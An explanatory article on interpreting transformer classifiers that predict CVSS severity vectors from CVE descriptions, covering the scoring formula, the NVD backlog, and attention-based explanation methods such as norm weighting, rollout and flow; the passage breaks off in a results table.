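# Explaining transformer severity predictions with attention weights and input saliency

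## What a severity model predicts and what an explanation of it must answer

Vulnerability severity prediction means estimating how serious a software flaw is from the short text that announces it. Transformer classifiers, which belong to the same family of neural networks as today's chatbots, can now do this automatically. Some come with an explanation, usually the description with the most important words in bold. The model makes eight separate predictions, and a formula turns them into a score. A further calculation selects the words to bold, and it may or may not match what the model did. An analyst who sees "remote attacker" in bold beside a score of 9.8 will probably take those two words as the reason for the score, which they may or may not be.

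### CVE records and CVSS vectors

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record is the public entry for one vulnerability. It holds an identifier, a short description and at least one link to an advisory or report. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the records, and many CNAs are the vendors of the affected products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every record. For years, NVD analysts then added the information users need to plan repairs, including a severity score.

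The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard owned by FIRST, a US non-profit serving computer-security incident response teams. Although there is a fourth version, *Helping CNAs Generate CVSS Scores Faster and More Confidently Using XAI* (2024), a Université Laval paper on explaining such predictions, uses version 3.1 because most earlier research did. In version 3.1, an analyst makes eight judgements about the flaw itself, called the base metrics. Optional metrics, which the NVD leaves out, cover whether anyone has published attack code and how a particular organisation has set up the software.

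| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with Scope Changed: Low 0.68, High 0.5) |
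| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged, Changed (no number; selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
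| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the component working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The eight values, written in order, make up the CVSS vector. *CVSS-BERT* (Shahid and Debar, 2021) introduced a set of transformer classifiers that predict the vector and mark the words behind each prediction. It gives the example of CVE-2018-4878, a bug in Adobe Flash Player that let the program keep using memory it had already released. The first four values in the bug's vector are AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, and the other four are S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. An attacker can exploit it over a network, at will, with no account and no help from a victim, and the loss is total on all three impact metrics, which are the last three values.

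The table allows 2,592 different vectors, but 66 of them cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). The Flash Player vector is one of the four most common.

### From the vector to the score

The formula has one part for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does. As long as Scope is Unchanged, it runs:

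Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Score = the smaller of (Impact + Exploitability) and 10, rounded up to one decimal place

ISS stands for impact sub-score. If Impact comes out at zero, so does the whole score.

For the Flash Player vector, Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. Three High impacts give an ISS of 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873. The sum is 9.760. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 9.8, which is Critical on FIRST's scale (9.0 and above; High starts at 7.0, Medium at 4.0).

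Small edits to the vector move the score by quite different amounts.

| Change to the Flash Player vector | Exploitability | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.887 | 5.873 | 9.760 | 9.8 |
| User Interaction Required | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| Privileges Required Low | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| Privileges Required High | 1.235 | 5.873 | 7.108 | 7.2 |
| User Interaction Required and Privileges Required Low | 2.068 | 5.873 | 7.941 | 8.0 |

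A score of 8.8 can therefore mean either that a victim has to open something or that the attacker needs an ordinary account. Both conditions have the value 0.62, so the score alone can't be used to tell which one applied. Their effects also aren't additive, since each condition alone lowers the score by a full point, while the two together lower it by 1.8.

The impact metrics depend on each other even more. Lowering Availability from High to Low reduces the Flash Player score from 9.8 to 9.4. When Confidentiality and Integrity are None, the same change reduces the score from 7.5 to 5.3. With Scope Changed, Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and the score formula multiplies the total by 1.08 before capping it at 10. If the Flash Player flaw had crossed a security boundary, its score would be 10.0 whether Availability was High, Low or None.

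These constants were chosen only to fit a set of severity ratings. According to Mell and colleagues, the CVSS maintainers sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by expert judgement, then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the result. The specification gives no rationale for the individual numbers or for the fifteenth power. Still, the fit is decent. Mell and colleagues had twelve experts compare the 66 common vectors, pooled the answers, and found that official scores lay on average 0.13 points from the nearest scoring system consistent with those answers.

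### Why the database needs help

Choosing the eight values takes an expert, and there are no longer enough experts for the number of records. The NVD fell behind in early 2024. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) reports that published CVE records grew by 38.4% that year, and that the NVD had analysed only 6.6% of the records that arrived during the slowdown from February to May.

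It never caught up. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to analyse everything. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's staff had "enriched" nearly 42,000 records in 2025 (its word for adding scores and product lists), 45% more than in any earlier year, and the backlog was still there. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, list what now gets priority:

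- flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains;
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in software that counts as critical under Executive Order 14028.

All other records still enter the database, labeled "lowest priority" and with no date for analysis. NIST also moved backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when a CNA has supplied one. Users can request an exception by email. Many flaws now have only the vendor's score, and others have no score at all.

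The number of CVEs has grown again. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November; the tracker CVE.ICU, whose counts run slightly lower, had 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI tools. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST asked the public in August how it should bring AI and automation into the NVD, with answers due by 13 October.

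A new record always has a description, and the appeal of a severity model is that it could turn that description into the missing vector within seconds.

### How a transformer classifier reads a description

The model takes over the analyst's part of the job, choosing values. In CVSS-BERT the steps are as follows.

A tokenizer splits the description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Remote" stays whole, while "xss", the usual abbreviation for cross-site scripting, becomes "x" and "ss". A special classification token (CLS), which doesn't represent any word in the text, comes first.

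The model then gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers learned for it during training (512 in CVSS-BERT), and combines this with information about the token's position. At this point, "attacker" has the same representation in every description, except for the position information.

Attention layers add context to each token's vector. For each token, a layer compares the token's vector with the vectors of all tokens in the text and turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. It then mixes information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights and adds the mixture to the token's old vector. The vector for "attacker" can then include the information that the attacker is "unauthenticated". Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned comparison, and a small conventional network then processes each vector. CVSS-BERT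 has four such layers, and the original base-size BERT has twelve. By the top layer, the vector in the position of "attacker" blends information from the whole description, which is a large part of why it is hard to trace a prediction back to single words.

After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the CLS vector. Attention has fed it information from all the other tokens, so it can serve as a summary of the text. A final layer converts it into logits, one raw score for each possible value of the metric. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For example, a Privileges Required classifier might produce logits of 3 for None, 1 for Low and 0 for High. The powers are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the model predicts None.

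Shahid and Debar trained a separate model of this kind for each of the eight metrics. A short program combines the eight predictions into a vector and applies the formula.

### What the question "why?" can refer to

Someone looking at a predicted 9.8 may want to know why the model chose a particular metric value, such as "Privileges Required: None". Answering this requires measuring how much each word contributed to the logit for that value in that metric's classifier. There are eight classifiers, so a full answer has eight sets of highlighted words. A display with a single set for the whole record shows either one metric or a blend of several, and it should make clear which.

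How well a few highlighted words can explain a prediction varies by metric. Dixit and colleagues tested a small language model on 36,325 descriptions from 2024 and got above 90% accuracy on Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, User Interaction and Scope, which they attribute to explicit wording. Accuracy was lowest on Privileges Required, at 78.8%. Ma and colleagues studied the bug reports and mailing-list posts that precede a CVE record. They treat the evidence for all four exploitability metrics as scattered and implicit, and only Scope and the three impacts as having stable wording. The two studies agree that Scope is explicit and that Privileges Required is not. They differ on the other six metrics, since Dixit and colleagues describe the three impacts as less dependent on keywords. Finished NVD descriptions are tidier than bug reports, which may explain the disagreement on Attack Vector,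 Attack Complexity and User Interaction but is unlikely to explain the one on the impacts. For Privileges Required, an explanation that attributes the whole prediction to one or two words deserves some suspicion.

Analysts often want to know why the model chose None when Low looked just as likely. That depends on the gap between the two logits. Softmax responds only to differences, so adding 1 to all three logits in the example above leaves every probability unchanged. A word that raises all three by the same amount would look important in an explanation of the None logit, even though it didn't affect the choice. A word can also raise the None logit while making None less likely relative to Low. If "user" adds 0.5 to None and 2 to Low, its contribution to the None logit is positive, but it narrows None's lead over Low by 1.5. For this reason, *Helping CNAs Generate CVSS Scores Faster and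 More Confidently Using XAI* argues for explanations that cover all values of a metric, so that an analyst can see how close a record came to a different classification.

Human scorers already justify their ratings in this way when they disagree. For CVE-2024-45335, the submitting organisation chose Adjacent for Attack Vector and NIST chose Local, noting that the vulnerable component parses the file locally. Other reasons are harder to show by highlighting words. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) records a case where CERT/CC, a coordination centre for vulnerability reports, had rated Availability Low and the NVD analyst rated it High, with the reason "No limiting factors for availability listed". The analyst based the rating on something the text left out, which highlighting cannot mark.

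In a pipeline like CVSS-BERT, a word can affect the final score only by shifting the logits enough to change a metric's value, which the formula then uses to compute a new score. Suppose a description contains "crafted link" and the User Interaction classifier gives Required a probability of 97%, for a score of 8.8. If deleting the phrase lowers the probability to 60%, the prediction is still Required and the score is still 8.8. If it lowers the probability to 45%, the prediction changes to None and the score rises to 9.8. Where the formula has hit its cap, as in the Changed Scope example, a word could change Availability from High to None without changing the score. An explanation of a 9.8 therefore has to show which words determined each metric and how much each metric contributed to the score in that particular vector. The second part is arithmetic that anyone can check. Dixit and colleagues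 ran their own CVSS calculator over 86,870 NVD records and matched the official score every time, so when a system applies the formula, any error in the score comes from a wrong metric value.

That holds only if the system applies the formula. Dixit and colleagues also asked their language model, before any fine-tuning, to write a vector and a score together for 2,000 CVEs. The score agreed with the vector in 3.4% of cases, so explaining such a score through the metrics would be false. After fine-tuning on examples that listed the metrics first, the model's scores and vectors almost always agreed.

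To decide whether to patch the flaw today, a security team also needs to know whether attackers are exploiting it and whether its own systems are exposed (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even when the question is clear, the words a method highlights can be good or bad as an explanation in two unrelated ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its prediction.

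The words a display highlights can differ from the words that led to the model's prediction, as an invented case shows. Suppose a vendor makes web software, and nearly all its past records have Attack Vector: Network. A classifier trained on those records learns to predict Network from the vendor's name, which is a shortcut because the name goes with the label but isn't a reason for it. The model then receives a new description, "A flaw in the vendor's portal allows a remote attacker to run arbitrary code." It predicts Network because of the name, but the display puts "remote attacker" in bold. Analysts would accept that explanation because they would have picked the same phrase themselves, and the prediction is correct.

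When the vendor later starts selling a device with a flaw that an attacker can reach only through its USB port, the model again predicts Network because of the vendor's name. With the other seven values as in the Flash Player vector, the record gets a score of 9.8 (Critical) instead of the correct 6.8 (Medium). A faithful display would have put the vendor's name in bold the first time, and that odd emphasis would have warned readers of the problem.

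Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst outcome. They give the example of a judge who believes that the explanation of a reoffending prediction shows how the model reasoned. They also conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, a point many evaluations ignore. Anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation, so expert approval measures only plausibility. For the same reason, they reject comparing the highlighted words with words that humans have marked as correct to test faithfulness. A model may be wrong, or right for bad reasons, and a faithful explanation then has to show the bad reasons.

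Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighting had no connection to how the model reached its predictions.

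Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or even for a given region of inputs, rather than require perfection. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two disagree, and one such input is weak grounds for calling the explanation unfaithful. Word highlighting has a built-in limit of this sort because it assumes that words contribute independently. In "no authentication required", neither "no" nor "authentication" is much use to a Privileges Required classifier without the other. In severity scoring, measuring degrees of faithfulness means testing each metric's classifier separately, since highlights that are faithful enough for User Interaction may be of little use for Privileges Required.

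## Extracting word importance from attention weights

Attention weights can be used to guess which words a severity model relied on, and they take no extra computation because the model already produces them while processing the description. They are never negative and each set adds up to 1, so they look like percentages of importance. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call displaying them the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model, but warn against equating attention with explanation because of how the weights enter the calculation.

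### What an attention weight measures

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) describes the original transformer, in which each attention head multiplies a token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, all shorter than the original vector. Queries and keys determine how much information one token receives from another, and values contain that information.

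To update token *i*, the head compares its query with the key of every token *j*. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The head divides each dot product by the square root of the key length, d_k, and applies softmax:

α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_k)

output_i = sum over j of α_ij × v_j

Stacking the queries, keys and values of the whole text into matrices Q, K and V gives the usual formula, Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V. The formula divides by √d_k because dot products tend to grow with d_k, the number of dimensions in each query and key vector, and very large dot products would push softmax into a range where the model hardly learns.

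Suppose keys have 64 entries and the CLS token's query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of "unauthenticated", "attacker" and "allows". Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies the value vector of "unauthenticated" by 0.67 before adding it to the mixture for CLS. The weight does not measure how large that value vector is or what the rest of the model does with the mixture.

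### Reducing the weights to one number per word

For a description of 50 tokens, each attention head produces a 50 × 50 grid of weights. BERT-small, which has the same four layers and 512-number vectors as CVSS-BERT, has eight heads per layer and therefore produces 32 grids. BERT-base produces 144. Explaining a prediction with these weights means reducing the grids to one number per word, which involves several choices that can each change how the words rank.

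How well attention weights reflect word importance can depend heavily on the layer. Abnar and Zuidema measured this in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared those changes with the attention from CLS. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. The last layer is the obvious choice because the classifier reads the CLS vector right after it, but its agreement with an importance test should be checked first.

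Attention in the last layer can also be very even. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports an entropy of 3.89 nats for attention from the CLS token in the last layer of BERT-base before fine-tuning. An even spread over about 49 tokens would give the same entropy, so the differences in weight between words are likely to be small.

A row of the grid shows how much one token attends to each of the others, and a column shows how much all the tokens attend to one. Explanations of classifiers often use the CLS row, as *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) does in one version of its method. Averaging each column instead makes little sense in the last layer, where only the CLS row affects the prediction. In lower layers the other rows matter too, because later layers can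 pass their results on to CLS.

Clark and colleagues found that attention heads differ a lot. In BERT-base, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Another head links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. Averaging over heads mixes these patterns and gives a head with hardly any output the same weight as one that changes the vector substantially. Choosing a single head avoids the mixing, but with 32 to choose from, there will often be one that happens to highlight the expected phrase. Picking it for that reason makes the explanation plausible by construction but gives no evidence that it is faithful to the model.

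**Word pieces.** Clark and colleagues sum the attention weights to a word's pieces and average the weights from them, so each word's outgoing attention still totals 1. If CLS gives 0.06 to "x" and 0.09 to "ss", then "xss" gets 0.15. But summing favours words with many pieces, and vulnerability descriptions are full of function names and file paths. A path in ten pieces with 0.02 each gets 0.20 and outranks "remote" at 0.15. Averaging over the pieces would give the path 0.02, but the word scores would no longer add up to 1. A display of word scores should at least include the rule used to combine the pieces.

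### Why the most attended word can matter least

A more basic problem remains whichever of these choices is made, because an attention weight is only one of two factors in a product. For example, in a Privileges Required classifier with one head whose output goes straight into the logits, a word's contribution to each logit is its attention weight times the amount its value vector would add at a weight of 1.

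| Word | Attention weight | Value's effect on None | Contribution to None | Value's effect on Low | Contribution to Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| allows | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| unauthenticated | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| user | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

"Allows" receives 70% of the attention, so a display of attention weights would put it in bold, but it has the smallest effect on the None logit. It raises both the None and Low logits by 0.07, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. "Unauthenticated" widens None's lead over Low by 0.60, and "user" narrows it by 0.35.

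The table has only one column of weights because the model computes attention before the logits, so the weights are the same for None, Low and High. CVSS-BERT's weights can differ between metrics, but they can't show why the model predicted None over Low. The weights are also always positive, even for words that count against the prediction.

In long texts, very different weights can even produce the same output. For example, if the value vectors have one entry and three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 pass an output of 2 to the rest of the model, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle word has the most attention in the first case and the least in the second. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that such alternatives generally exist when a text has more tokens than the value vectors have entries, which is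 64 in BERT. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof largely ignores a constraint from the limited size of the keys. For descriptions of fewer than 64 tokens, the problem should rarely arise.

### Norm-weighted attention

The size of the value vectors is fairly easy to take into account. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output as a sum with one term per token:

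y_i = sum over j of α_ij × f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here f(x_j) is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix W_O has mapped it back to the model's full dimension. They measure how much token *j* contributes by the norm ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ instead of α_ij alone. For a layer with several heads, they add up the terms of all heads before taking the norm. This solves part of the problem with averaging heads, since a head with a small output counts for little and opposite outputs cancel.

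If the three vectors in the table above have lengths of 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0, the norm-weighted scores are 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30. "Unauthenticated" now ranks first, as it should. But "allows" still ranks above "user", and "user" has a positive score even though it lowers the None logit. A length has no direction, so the method can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

In BERT-base, the correction is large for some tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the attention weight α with the vector length ‖f(x)‖ on 992 Wikipedia passages. For SEP, a marker that BERT puts at the end of each text, the rank correlation was −0.69, so a high weight usually went with a short vector and their product stayed small. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but the weights alone showed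 no such pattern. Norm-weighting may therefore help with security terms, which are rare in general English, although the study did not include security text.

They also tested the method on translation, where people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Using the best layer for each method, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with norms. This measures agreement with human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a test of faithfulness, but the improvement does show that the weights alone were missing information.

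Norm-weighting covers the attention heads but not the residual connection, which adds a token's old vector to the new mixture. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows. They then calculated what share of a token's new vector comes from the other tokens.

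| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | BERT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Weights, with the old vector assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 48.1% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual old vector | 22.3% | 29.6% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 27.2% |

Each layer carries over about three quarters or more of a token's vector, although the attention weights alone make it look as if context replaces nearly all of it. This calculation leaves out the small feed-forward network in each layer.

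### Attention sinks

The SEP result is one case of a general pattern. In the passages that Clark and colleagues studied, over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to SEP, when an even spread would have given it about 1/64. At the SEP position, heads put more than 90% of their attention on SEP tokens, so they collected very little information about the rest of the text for other heads to use. In the head that links objects to verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to SEP is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. Brunner and colleagues found something similar. When they subtracted the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, the SEP peak disappeared.

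Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same behaviour in a BERT model they had fine-tuned for classification, which is closer to a severity model. One of its heads put almost all its attention weight on SEP, full stops and commas, whose value vectors were small.

Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries very little information. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it received almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. They argue that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. In their experiment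 with Gemma 7B, a one-word change to a prompt spread much further through the model without the first token.

Softmax is a large part of the cause. Its weights must add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when it has no useful information to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this makes a sink necessary in a simple task, where a head must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. The head needs the value vectors of ordinary tokens at the trigger, so it can't shrink them to output zero elsewhere. Instead, it must put nearly all the weight on a token whose value is close to zero. With ReLU in place of softmax, the weights can all be zero, and no sink is necessary. The proof covers models in which each token attends only to the text before it. BERT attends in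 both directions, so the proof supports this explanation for severity classifiers but doesn't establish it.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing single heads with high first-token attention made almost no difference to three models' scores on a general knowledge test. But *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks often gather context from the words before them. A heavily weighted full stop in a CVE description may therefore be a sink or hold a summary of the sentence, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

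Most displays delete the special tokens and rescale the remaining weights, which can distort word importance if each head is rescaled separately. Suppose an idle head gives 0.96 to SEP, 0.03 to "portal" and 0.01 to "remote", while an active head gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. Averaging the two heads without rescaling gives "portal" 0.115 and "remote" 0.305. Rescaling each head first changes the idle head's word weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and the active head's to 0.25 and 0.75, so the two words tie at 0.50 because the idle head now counts as much as the active one. If raw weights have to be used, it is better to average first and rescale afterwards.

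Developers can also train models with weaker sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a softmax that can output exactly zero, and a learned gate that can shut off a head's output. Su and colleagues list recent language models with gates or with a built-in place for surplus attention. These changes are made during pre-training, so they don't help with a severity classifier that already exists.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

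Norm-weighting and careful handling of attention sinks improve estimates of word importance within one layer. But by the last layer each position holds a blend of words, so attention to the "attacker" position is partly attention to other words. Brunner and colleagues found that a word's own share of its vector shrinks from layer to layer, although it usually remains the largest single share. Attributing a position's attention weight to its original word is therefore partly right, but less accurate in deeper models.

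Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout traces the weights back to the input. For each layer, it averages the heads into one grid W and mixes in the residual connection at equal strength:

A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own vector. Rollout then multiplies the grids of all layers, from last to first. This sums over every path from an input word to the final CLS vector, weighting each path by the product of the shares along it.

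Here is the calculation for two layers and three tokens. The numbers in each row refer to CLS, "unauthenticated" and "attacker", in that order.

| Layer and receiving token | Attention weights (W) | With the residual (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "unauthenticated" | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "attacker" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
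| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |

Information from "unauthenticated" can reach the final CLS vector through any of the three positions in layer 1:

0.60 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.32

For "attacker" the sum is:

0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.165 = 0.235

The remaining 0.445 belongs to CLS itself. In the raw layer 2 weights, "attacker" received three times as much attention as "unauthenticated". Rollout reverses the order because, in layer 1, the "attacker" position directed most of its attention to "unauthenticated".

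Attention flow uses the same grids but treats the numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the most that can flow from the final CLS vector to each input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest part. With two layers, the flow to "unauthenticated" is the smaller of 0.60 and 0.20, plus the smaller of 0.10 and 0.80, plus the smaller of 0.30 and 0.40, or 0.60 in total. For "attacker" it is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50. The method calculates each word separately, so the results don't add up to 1, and they tend to be closer together than rollout's. In deeper models the paths overlap and the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema state that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text length for flow and with the square for rollout. According to *AtMan* (2023), flow takes too much computation for large language models and has caused difficulties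 even with BERT.

Abnar and Zuidema checked their verb model's last-layer results for CLS against word replacement and against gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. They used only gradients to check the results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film review sentiment.

| Method | Verb model, word replacement | Verb model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
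|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The gain on the verb task is impressive, but that task nearly always depends on one noun. On sentiment classification with a fine-tuned BERT model, which is much more like severity prediction, all three methods are close to useless as a guide to the gradients. The test covered only 100 examples, and the differences between the methods are far smaller than the variation from one example to the next (about 0.2).

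Rollout's equal weighting of attention and residual is probably a weakness. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the share of context in BERT-small at 27.2%, well below the 48.1% that follows from rollout's assumption. Repeating the worked example with one quarter attention and three quarters residual puts "attacker" (0.159) back above "unauthenticated" (0.155). The assumption may be less wrong for CLS, which takes in a relatively large amount of context in the later layers. Still, a ranking that depends on an arbitrary constant isn't a strong basis for an explanation, and it would be sensible to try several constants before showing a ranking.

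Rollout and flow also inherit the older problems. They use α without the value vectors, so a sink passes on its large weight at every layer, and they leave out the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads and does not claim that it tracks the model's actual vectors. In generative language models, such as those that write out a CVSS vector as text, each token attends only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods will then favour the beginning of the text unless the user corrects for it.

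Eggen and colleagues point out that attention flows are Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors in a way that satisfies several fairness conditions, and that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values. However, these conditions only cover how the flow through the attention grids is divided, and that flow may have little to do with the logit for "Privileges Required: None".

Neither raw attention weights nor rollout uses the logits. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies the same rollout formula to images, notes that the result is the same whichever class has the highest logit. Rollout is therefore no better than the raw weights at explaining why a model chose None over Low. Methods that multiply attention by the gradient of a chosen logit give results specific to that logit's class.

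## Experiments on whether attention explains a prediction

Attention weights could have all these flaws and still pick out the right words most of the time. Most experiments testing this come from an unresolved dispute that began in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the evidence did not prove this.

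The case against attention has three premises:

- An explanation should roughly agree with other ways of measuring which words matter.
- If the attention weights are the reason for a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
- Removing the words with the highest weights should affect the prediction more than removing other words.

Jain and Wallace tested the first two. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the third in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

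Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the debate mostly concerned an older and simpler kind of model than BERT. In these models, a recurrent network, usually a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. One attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Because each word has a single weight, there is no layer or head to choose, and a wrong choice can't explain a bad result.

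### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace used ten datasets for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the predicted probabilities change when a word is deleted.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes in the seven classification datasets. The "averaging model" in the last column processes each word separately instead of using a recurrent network.

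| Data | Attention and gradients, recurrent model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
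| World or business news (AG News) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
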